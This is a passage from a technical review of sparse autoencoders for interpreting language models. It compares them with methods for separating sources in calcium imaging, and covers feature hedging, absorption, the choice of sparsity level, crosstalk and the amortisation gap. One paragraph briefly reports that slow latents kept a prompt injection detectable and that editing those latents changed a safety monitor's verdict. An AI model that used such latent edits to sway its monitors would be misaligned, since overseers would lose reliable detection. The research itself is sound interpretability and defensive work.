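The published version of *Priors in Time* calls its method a Temporal SAE, but *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same name for a different method. This second method distinguishes high-level variables, such as meaning and intent, from low-level ones, such as a word's grammatical gender. It reserves some latents for the high-level variables and trains them to have similar activities at neighbouring tokens. But a feature can matter throughout a passage without being active at every word. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly.

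Luo and colleagues avoid choosing the slow latents in advance. Each latent in their Persistent SAE has a state z that follows

z(t) = λ z(t − 1) + (1 − λ) s(t)

where s is a sparse, nonnegative input and the SAE learns a separate λ for each latent. Apart from the factor 1 − λ, this is the equation that CNMF uses for calcium, with s in place of spikes. A state with λ = 0.9 halves in about seven tokens, and one with the highest permitted value, 0.999, in about 690. A concept that activates at scattered words can therefore leave a continuous trace, as separate spikes do in a calcium recording. In a language model, though, the equation is only a convenient assumption.

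Most latents learned a fast decay, and a small minority learned a slow one. A classifier using the slowest latents identified a text's subject almost as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. Reconstruction stayed competitive with standard SAEs. The sparsity rule applies only to the input, which averages 20 active latents per token, so the state can contain many more. When the researchers also limited the state to 20 entries, its accuracy stayed within the range of the standard SAEs.

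### Predicting from an earlier layer

Because the residual stream is a running sum, most of what one layer contains is still there several layers later. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, subtract this part before they train an SAE. They use ordinary regularized regression to predict the later activation h₂ from the earlier one h₁, and keep the remainder:

r = h₂ − (P h₁ + p)

where P is a matrix and p a constant vector. The SAE learns to rebuild r. To recover the full activation, the method adds back the prediction, starting from the *reconstructed* earlier layer.

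On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, this lowered the share of variance explained from 0.82–0.90 to 0.78–0.86, depending on the number of active latents. The directions in each dictionary also overlapped less. Although ReSAE's reconstructions were less accurate, the language model predicted text better with them at every sparsity level when reconstructions of the original activations replaced all four layers. In a second test, where errors could build up from layer to layer, ordinary SAEs were better with few active latents and ReSAE was better with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, the second test raised the model's loss by 0.74–1.09 with ReSAE and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

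Each ReSAE reconstruction builds on the one before, so latents from all four layers can help reconstruct the last layer, while an ordinary SAE has only that layer's latents. Part of ReSAE's improvement may come from these extra latents rather than from cleaner features.

Tests of individual latents gave mixed results. ReSAE improved sparse probing, especially with few active latents (from 0.849 to 0.879 with 40). But in spurious correlation removal on Pythia, it scored lower in all eight settings. Poduval and colleagues think deleting ReSAE latents in several layers at once may also remove useful signal.

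ReSAE describes what the network has added since the earlier layer, whereas an ordinary SAE describes everything a layer contains. If the network detects a dog at layer 6 and carries that information unchanged to layer 12, ReSAE treats the dog feature as part of the background at layer 12. This makes ReSAE useful for studying where the network computes things, but a researcher who wants to know everything the model represents at layer 12 would have to combine the dictionaries of several layers.

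### Subtracting the background or modelling it

Subtraction is safest when the background cannot contain the sources. The mean vector nearly meets this condition, because subtracting a constant leaves every difference between tokens intact. Dropping the first token is also reasonable if the research question does not involve it. Persistent context and carried-forward signals are riskier to subtract because they include features as well as background.

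Removing what the context predicts probably does little harm to a search for features of single words, but it could remove the information a safety monitor needs. In a test by Luo and colleagues, slow latents kept a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a text to hijack the model) detectable long after it appeared, and changing those latents altered a monitoring model's verdict.

Modelling the background preserves it for later study and allows the program to correct its first estimate. But the fit can then assign background signal to the features, or the reverse, so the model needs a constraint that only one of them satisfies. In a calcium movie, a small footprint is such a constraint. Limiting the number of active latents is a weaker one, because background can leak into an active latent's direction without changing that number. Requiring the background to be slow is also weaker, because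 some features are just as slow. The best available compromise is probably to fit a separate background term with few dimensions together with the features, and to keep it. The researcher can then remove that term from the running network, as Sun and colleagues did with single directions, and see whether the model's predictions change.

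## Setting the number of sources and the sparsity level

An analyst also has to decide how many sources to look for. In a calcium movie, the tissue determines that number, and the analyst can roughly check it. Active cells appear as spots of a known size, and anatomy limits how many cell bodies fit in the field of view. If a program returns 2,000 components for a patch with room for 300 cells, most of the components are not cells.

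Nobody can count features this way. ICA doesn't require choosing the number of sources because it returns at most one component per channel. CNMF requires a similar choice on a small scale, the number of background patterns. An SAE requires choosing both the width of the dictionary and L0, the average number of latents active per token. Both settings affect which directions the SAE learns, although researchers often treat L0 as a neutral trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

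### Too few latents

Suppose a network has a punctuation feature with direction (1, 0) and a comma feature with direction (0, 1). The comma feature is active only when the punctuation feature is too. In an artificial text, the recording is (1, 0) for the 30% of tokens that activate punctuation alone, (1, 1) for the 10% that activate both, and (0, 0) for the rest.

Now give an SAE a single latent with direction u, of length one, and no biases. The best activity for a recording h is u · h, which leaves a squared error of ‖h‖² − (u · h)². Averaged over all tokens, the error is

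0.5 − uᵀMu, where M has the rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1)

M is the average of hhᵀ. The best u is its leading eigenvector, (0.96, 0.29), which lies 17 degrees away from the punctuation feature:

| Direction of the latent | Error, punctuation alone | Error, comma | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Best direction (0.96, 0.29) | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| Equal mixture (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |
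| Comma (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.400 |

The best latent is a mix of the two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use the same probabilities and call this effect feature hedging. They also trained SAEs with one latent. In one run, the second feature accompanied the first 20% of the time and never occurred alone. For this case, the calculation above predicts that the second feature's share of the latent will be 0.24 times the first's. In the trained latent, it was about a quarter of the first's.

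Correlated features can mix even without a hierarchy. If the second feature was more likely when the first was present, the single latent included some of it, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. If the second feature was less likely when the first was present, the latent included a *negative* amount of it, and the penalty did not help. Independent features did not mix, because the decoder bias represented the second feature's average. With two latents, the SAE separated both the positively and the negatively correlated pair, so the missing latent had caused the mixing.

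To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They compared the old latents with those of a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should no longer include whatever the new ones represent. At every width from 128 to 65,536, the old latents' directions changed more along the new latents than along random directions. Random directions are again an easy baseline, but the effect was also much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, which is stronger evidence because it is expected from hedging.

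### L0 too low

A feature can have its own latent and still go unrepresented at a particular token. If five features are active and the SAE may use only three latents, the latents for two of those features stay off. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the active latents then learn to include components of the two missing features.

One experiment used synthetic data built from 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions. On average, 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. Better training would not have helped, because at that L0 the mixed dictionary had a lower error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88). Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting error against sparsity, and on that basis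 they would reject the correct dictionary.

A short calculation shows why training favours mixtures. Suppose that latent i is active at a token where feature j is also present, but j's latent was not selected. Tilting the direction of latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error there by about 2ε times the product of the two activities. At other tokens, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². If both activities are 1 and ε is 0.1, the reduction is about 0.2 and the increase about 0.01. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training that starts there will move away from it.

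The proof omits the biases and predicts a positive mixture for any two features that sometimes occur together. In experiments with biases, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could therefore contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Adding that latent to the activations would steer the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

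### Signs of a wrong L0

Latents that absorb the same frequent feature become more alike, as do latents that absorb the same background. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. In their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best near that L0. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may contain many such mixtures.

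The measure is better at exposing an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, it barely changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. It could also mislead if the network gives related features similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it alongside other tests, and think it is most useful for models in fields that lack labelled data for probing, such as biology or chemistry.

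When the right L0 is uncertain, it is safer to start too high than too low. In the artificial data, an SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of its mixtures. A program that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

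The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A single L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed to be active too often. BatchTopK SAEs, which apply a single threshold to all latents after training, did worse at a high L0 than JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent.

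Too high an L0 also weakens the sparsity assumption. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small network with eight channels represented 22 features. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on it and counted how many features had a latent with a closely matching direction:

| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Features with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
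| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The error fell as the dictionary got worse. This case is extreme because eight independent directions can rebuild any recording in eight channels, so a limit of 9 or 13 rules out almost nothing. An L0 of 200 is far below the 2,304 channels of Gemma 2 2B, but far above the 25 active latents for which the coherence test could guarantee a unique decomposition with 32,768 directions. Raising L0 to avoid mixtures therefore makes the activities harder to determine.

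### Too many latents

A wider dictionary may replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent in Gemma 2 2B for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. This kind of split does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise and together cover the whole concept.

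Feature absorption is more misleading. A general latent falls silent wherever a more specific latent is active, and the specific latent's direction takes in the general feature. The merged account of dogs and *animals other than dogs* in the earlier sections was an example. It also appears in the punctuation example once the SAE has two latents:

| Account | First latent | Second latent | Error | Average L0 |
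|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | Punctuation with some comma | None | 0.070 | 0.4 |
| Two latents, separate | Punctuation | Comma | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two latents, absorbed | Punctuation, silent at commas | Comma plus punctuation | 0 | 0.4 |

With one latent, the reconstruction error favours a mixture of the two true features, which is hedging. With two latents, the true features and the absorbed solution both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the sparsity rule favours the absorbed one. Adding latents therefore removes hedging in this example but causes absorption, and the training objective doesn't favour the two true features at any number of latents.

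The clearest real case in *A is for Absorption* is a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", which activates its own latent instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect. A person who looked only at the first latent's strongest examples would not notice that it misses "short".

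The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent dominates. It also covers only spelling and depends on thresholds they set by hand. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated its false positive rate.

In the same spelling task, the cleanest first-letter latents appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the 200 that worked best for sparse probing. The researchers warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these findings, because the results varied from letter to letter. The best L0 seems to depend on which concept one is looking for.

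### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in a fixed order and require the first m₁ to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first m₂, and so on. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

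Σₘ ‖h − (D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ + b₂)‖²

Here D₁…ₘ and z₁…ₘ are the directions and activities of the first m latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In the punctuation example, let the first latent form the small dictionary and both latents the large one:

| Account | Error of the first latent alone | Error of both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
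| Separate | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| First latent tilted by 9 degrees | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

Absorption now raises the loss substantially, because the small dictionary has no comma latent to take over when the punctuation latent is inactive. But a new mixture, with about half the tilt of the one-latent solution, has the lowest summed loss. The inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow SAEs.

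On the spelling task, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to 0.05, and the number of latents needed per first letter fell from three to one. But the variance explained also fell, from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

The harm from hedging is harder to quantify. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving the inner dictionaries less weight. With one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. But when the specific features were active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's tokens, no single weight suited all three. On Gemma, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved most measures.

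Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best of the designs they compared, although they reconstructed the data poorly. The data contained hierarchies, which nesting is designed to preserve. Shi and colleagues point out that, in a language model, nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

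### Keeping what recurs

Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep only the latents that reappear. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gerasimov and colleagues that estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied subspaces that reappeared across runs. This suggests that different runs may divide the same information along different axes.

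Repeating the training at one width cannot reveal hedging or absorption. In the one-latent example, the mixture at 17 degrees is the best solution, so every successful run would find it. Comparing widths is more informative, because hedging decreases as the dictionary grows while absorption increases. If a latent keeps the same direction and activity in narrow and wide dictionaries, it is less likely to be a product of either. This comparison requires several full training runs, and keeping only the latents that stay the same also discards specific features that are too rare to appear in the narrower dictionaries.

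### Merging and deleting components

When calcium analysts merge and delete components, they go by shape and time course. Only some of their criteria have a counterpart in a network:

| Criterion in imaging | Counterpart in an SAE | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Footprints overlap | Directions are similar | Distinct features may have similar directions |
| Time courses match | Latents are active at the same tokens | Split latents often take turns |
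| Footprint has the size and shape of a cell | None | Coordinates have no spatial arrangement |
| Trace rises quickly and decays slowly | None | No known law governs a feature's activity |
| Signal stands out from the noise | Deleting the latent increases the error | Rare features contribute little to the average error |

The time course is the most misleading of these. If a program splits one cell in two, both pieces flash together, so the mistake is visible in their traces. But when an SAE splits a feature, the pieces tend to be active at different tokens, like the latents for capital and small l. Merging latents that are active together would not repair that split, and might join "comma" to "punctuation", which are separate features.

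Checking which latents are active together can still help to group those that cover one multidimensional feature. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues used such co-activation statistics to find groups for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing the latents' directions failed to separate these groups. Such a group may be a better unit than any single latent in it, but finding one does not give a general rule for merging latents.

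### Two readings of splitting

One interpretation of splitting is that there is no single right set of features. A network may represent punctuation in general as well as commas, full stops and question marks, and a wider dictionary describes it in finer detail. Experiments in which Leask and colleagues broke latents down into other latents support this view.

On the other reading, the training objective produces splits whether or not the network has finer features. Shi and colleagues report a test of this by Makelov and colleagues. The data came from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. More data would not have changed this. The extra latents may have lowered the total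 by fitting the random spread within each cloud, so the result may not carry over to activations with little noise. But it shows that splitting alone is not evidence of finer features.

The Matryoshka results support the same conclusion for first letters. Representing each letter in the same activations took three latents under one training rule and one under another, so at least some of the splitting came from the rule. Each reading can be true of different latents in the same dictionary.

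Changing the latents one at a time could test whether a network uses the finer features. If it does, each piece of a split should have its own effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE for GPT-2 Small spread a simple two-valued feature, the order of two names in a sentence, over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning, and the groups were mostly separate. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents have different roles. The weekday components that Shafran and colleagues found with semi-NMF passed a test of this kind.

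## Reading how active each source is at each moment

Separating sources involves finding their directions and reading how active each source is at each moment. Most programs do both tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an error. A program can badly misread the activities even when the directions are perfectly correct.

### Crosstalk between two directions

Suppose sources 1 and 2 have the directions

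v₁ = (1, 0)  v₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The vectors v₁ and v₂ both have length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If their activities are 1 and 0.3, the recording is h = v₁ + 0.3v₂ = (1.18, 0.24).

The simplest way to read source 2 is to project the recording onto its direction:

v₂ · h = 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.9

This is three times the true activity, and the extra 0.6 is crosstalk from source 1. Averaging the pixels inside a cell's outline is also a kind of projection, so two cells that share pixels contaminate each other's traces in the same way.

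Solving for both activities together removes the crosstalk. The projections onto v₁ and v₂ are 1.18 and 0.9, so the activities must satisfy

z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 1.18

0.6z₁ + z₂ = 0.9

The solution is 1 and 0.3. This is the same as reading source 2 with the filter (0, 1.25) instead of v₂. The filter is at right angles to v₁, so source 1 does not affect the reading.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls v₂ the feature's representation vector and the filter its probe vector. It proves that the two can be almost perpendicular and still allow accurate readings. This helps explain why an SAE's encoder and decoder have different weights for the same latent. The decoder estimates what a feature adds to the activations, and the encoder estimates how to read it, so neither has to be the feature's one true direction.

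Removing crosstalk amplifies noise. The filter (0, 1.25) has length 1.25, so it makes uncorrelated noise 25% larger than a projection would. If the cosine between the directions were 0.95, the noise would be 3.2 times as large as with a projection.

A threshold is a cruder remedy. Here are the readings of source 2 with a threshold of 0.7, which sets anything smaller to zero:

| True activities of sources 1 and 2 | Projection | Projection with threshold | Solving for both |
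|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 and 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The threshold removes the false reading of 0.6 in the first row, but it also removes real activity of 0.5 in the third. It doesn't correct the inflated reading in the second row, and slightly stronger crosstalk in the fourth row exceeds the threshold.

Another approach is to change the network so that its directions overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalized overlaps between an SAE's directions, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around the fixed dictionary. The penalty did not significantly change the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. But the dictionary applies to the altered model, so it does not help anyone read the original.

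### A third direction in the same plane

Now add source 3, with the direction v₃ = (0.8, −0.6). As in the earlier example of three sources in two channels, many accounts fit the recording exactly, including these:

| Account | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activities | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Without source 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.46 |

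The reading of 0.9 for source 2 was wrong when there were only two sources, but with three it is part of a set of activities that reproduces the data exactly. The matrix of directions no longer has an inverse, and its usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the solution in the last row, where all three sources are active.

No linear filter can solve this problem. A filter for source 2 that ignored sources 1 and 3 would have to be at right angles to both v₁ and v₃. Since those two directions span the plane, the filter would also be at right angles to v₂ and would not respond to source 2. We therefore have to use sparsity to choose among the explanations in the table. Two of them have only two active sources, and an L1 penalty selects the true one only because it happens to have the smaller sum.

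With many channels, linear reading can work approximately even if there are more sources than channels, because the crosstalk from each source can be small, though it adds up across sources. In a network with 768 channels and 4,096 features with random directions, if 40 features are active with an activity of 1, the crosstalk in a projection has a standard deviation of about 0.23. With a threshold of 0.7, about four silent features would appear active at each token, and a feature with an activity of 0.5 would be missed about 80% of the time.

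Garg and colleagues prove that the number of channels needed to guarantee accurate readings for every combination of k active features grows almost as fast as k² for linear reading, but roughly in proportion to k for a sparse solver. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 920 channels for a sparse solver and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical residual stream, with about 4,000 channels, falls between the two. Both formulas are for the worst case, and linear reading may do much better on the combinations that usually occur. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a simple nonlinearity to the linear filter, as in an SAE encoder, does not help much when features are either on or off.

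### Four ways to read activities

| Method | How it reads | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | One linear filter per component | No more components than channels |
| NMF | Nonnegative least squares at each moment | No unique answer in general if directions outnumber channels |
| Sparse coding | An iterative solver at each moment | Slow |
| SAE | One linear filter per latent, then a sparsity rule | Little correction for what else is active |

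Nonnegative least squares finds the nonnegative activities that best fit the recording. It can improve on a linear filter even with only two sources. Suppose source 1 has an activity of 1, source 2 is silent, and noise changes the recording from (1, 0) to (1, −0.08). Solving the two equations gives activities of 1.06 and −0.1. When the second activity can't be negative, the best fit is 1 and 0, which are the true values.

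Starting with all activities at zero, an iterative sparse solver repeats the kind of step that an SAE encoder takes only once:

z ← max(0, z + η(Dᵀ(h − Dz) − λ))

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight of the L1 penalty, and h − Dz is the part of the recording that the current activities don't explain. With only sources 1 and 2, no penalty and a step size of 0.625, the readings develop as follows:

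| Steps | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

After one step, both readings are scaled-down projections. Later steps remove the crosstalk because the solver subtracts source 1's estimated contribution before it updates source 2. FISTA is a faster version of this procedure.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks the direction with the largest projection, fits its activity, subtracts the result, and repeats the search on what remains. After each pick, it refits all the chosen activities together. In the example with three sources, it picks source 1, then source 2, and returns activities of exactly 1 and 0.3. A TopK encoder that used plain projections and kept two latents would also choose sources 1 and 2, but it would give activities of 1.18 and 0.9.

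### The amortisation gap

An SAE's one-step encoder is an example of amortised inference, which spreads the computation used in training over all later readings. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best readings such an encoder can give and those of an unrestricted solver.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero if there are more sources than channels and any two sources can be active together. The proof assumes that an encoder with a ReLU reads every sparse combination correctly and derives a contradiction:

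1. When source j is active alone, the filter for any other source i must give zero or less, so that the ReLU hides the crosstalk.
2. When i and j are both active, the filter must give exactly the activity of i. The ReLU no longer hides anything, so the crosstalk from j must be exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each filter responds only to its own source. That requires at least as many channels as sources.

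The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees shows the problem. If only one source is active, projection followed by a ReLU gives the correct activity for all three. If the activities are 1, 0.3 and 0, the same method returns 0.85, 0 and 0. A solver restricted to two active sources and nonnegative activities would recover the true values. Better training would not make the encoder right in every case, because the directions add up to zero, so a filter that gives 1 for its own source must give a total of −1 for the other two.

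The theorem covers exact recovery of every possible combination. It does not give the size of the gap, and O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier results guarantee that a one-step encoder gives good readings with high probability on suitable random data. If two features never occur together, crosstalk between them when both are active does not matter.

#### Measuring the gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 sources, eight channels and three active sources. They scored each method by matching each estimated activity to a true one and averaging the correlations. When they trained encoders directly on the true activities, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. When they supplied the true directions but not the activities, the larger encoders again did better than the SAE encoder, and optimizing the activities for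 each recording did best. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 sources, 200 channels and 20 active sources.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The median F1 score of these predictions was about 0.6 for an SAE and 0.83 for a version with a hidden layer in its encoder. An iterative sparse solver also scored about 0.6, which they attribute mainly to poor tuning. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the higher score may come from better directions rather than better estimates of how active each one is.

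To separate the two explanations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This barely improved recovery, but when FISTA used the *true* directions, recovery was nearly perfect even with 10,000 sources, so the learned directions were the main obstacle. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where optimization worked well because the directions were correct. Good directions are not always enough, however, since Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary may leave the activities undetermined.

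On real activations, the benefit of a better solver depends on the task. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a sparsely connected SAE with OMP on the same dictionary. About 82% of the latents they chose were the same, and refitting the activities lowered the relative error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much compute. For an ordinary SAE, OMP was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on Pythia-160M, optimizing the activities for each input made probes more selective and generally improved interventions. It also notes that better reconstruction often brings no such gains, and a strong solver's extra freedom can let it fit noise, as happens in matching-pursuit SAEs.

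### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty also makes the activities too small. For a single source with activity a and a direction of length one, the solver minimizes

½(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ. In the example with three sources, a penalty weight of 0.1 changes the readings from 1, 0.3 and 0 to 0.94, 0.24 and 0. The solver has found the right sources, but the reading for source 1 is 6% too low and the reading for source 2 is 21% too low. Multiplying both readings by the same factor would not correct this, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each.

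O'Neill and colleagues trace the effect to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1-penalized regression. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey identified it in SAEs in 2024 and called it feature suppression. Several later designs avoid or reduce it by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating how active they are. JumpReLU and TopK, for example, leave the values they keep unchanged. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to choose the active latents and another to estimate their activities. A solver can also use the L1 penalty only to choose the sources, then refit their activities without it, which would give exactly 1 and 0.3 in the example.

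None of these thresholds removes crosstalk. If an encoder's filter for source 2 gives 0.9 when the correct activity is 0.3, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 still returns 0.9. The ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.6 returns 0.3, but only because source 1 has an activity of exactly 1.

### Cleaning traces when the footprints are known

Many neuroscientists already have outlines of their cells, drawn by hand or by a program, and only need clean traces. Bao, Redington and colleagues (2022) show in *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that averaging the pixels inside an outline can include signals from other sources. Of four flashes they examined in one neuron's trace, only one had the shape of that neuron. The others came from a dendrite, the background and a neighbouring cell.

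If the outlines overlap, an analyst can calculate the crosstalk from the shared pixels and solve for the cells' activity together in each frame. Software from the Allen Institute does this by linear regression, but it only corrects for sources with an outline, which leaves out most axons and dendrites.

#### FISSA

*FISSA* (Keemink, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the area around each cell to estimate the contamination in its signal. It marks out a surrounding area four times as large as the cell and divides it into four parts. It averages the pixels in the cell and in each part to get five traces, then applies NMF to them. It keeps the component that is strongest in the cell relative to the surroundings. Because there are only five traces per cell, the method can run on an ordinary laptop.

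Keemink and colleagues tested it on simulated movies with increasing contamination, scoring each trace by its correlation with the true signal:

| Contamination | Raw trace | Subtraction | CNMF | FISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropil | 0.723 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Neuropil and an overlapping cell | 0.576 | 0.912 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| Both, and a bright source nearby | 0.585 | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.984 |

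Subtraction works well if the surroundings contain only diffuse background. When a bright source flashes nearby, subtraction also removes that flash from the cell's trace, producing false dips. FISSA can assign the flash to a separate component.

Another test used calcium recordings of 20 cells from the mouse visual cortex, with each cell's spikes recorded at the same time by an electrode. FISSA's traces matched the calcium signals predicted from the spikes better than the raw traces did (p = 0.0006), but not significantly better than traces from subtraction (p = 0.30) or CNMF (p = 0.43). The tissue was sparsely labelled, with few overlapping cells, so this data set hardly tested FISSA on overlapping cells, where it had the greatest advantage over subtraction. Twenty cells are also too few to show that the methods are equally good.

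Contamination can still change a scientific conclusion. In raw traces from awake mice, almost every neuron appeared to respond more strongly while the animal was running, with a median increase equivalent to 82%. The median increase was 38% after subtraction, 20% after FISSA and 8% after CNMF. In earlier electrode recordings, running increased the responses of only 20–50% of such neurons, which supports cleaning the traces but does not show which method was most accurate.

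#### Targeted NMF

Bao and colleagues point out that FISSA can misassign the signal of a neighbour that extends across several of its surrounding regions. Their method, TUnCaT, uses the outlines of the neighbours too. It collects the traces of the cell, each neighbouring cell and the nearby area outside all the outlines, subtracts the local background from each, and then factorizes them:

F_measured = M F_separate

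M is a square matrix whose entries give the contribution of each source to each measured trace. In the two-source example, it would have ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. The method learns M from the traces, so it can include contamination that the outlines do not show. The factorization alone could leave the measured traces unchanged and set M to the identity matrix, so TUnCaT penalizes large values in both factors.

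Bao and colleagues found TUnCaT more accurate than existing methods on real and simulated two-photon movies and on one-photon movies. In the real movies, accuracy was measured against people's judgment of which flashes belonged to a cell, so the simulated movies are the more objective test. TUnCaT does not use the model of calcium's rise and decay that helps CNMF and CNMF-E smooth their traces.

### Probing a network along a known direction

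An interpretability researcher is in a similar position after finding a direction for a concept, for example with the difference-in-means method. Projecting new activations onto that direction, like averaging the pixels inside an outline, includes crosstalk from everything that overlaps. Solving for several known directions together would remove the crosstalk among them, but not the crosstalk from directions the researcher has not found. FISSA handles unknown neighbours by using the regions around a cell, but a network has no counterpart to these regions or to the ring in CNMF-E.

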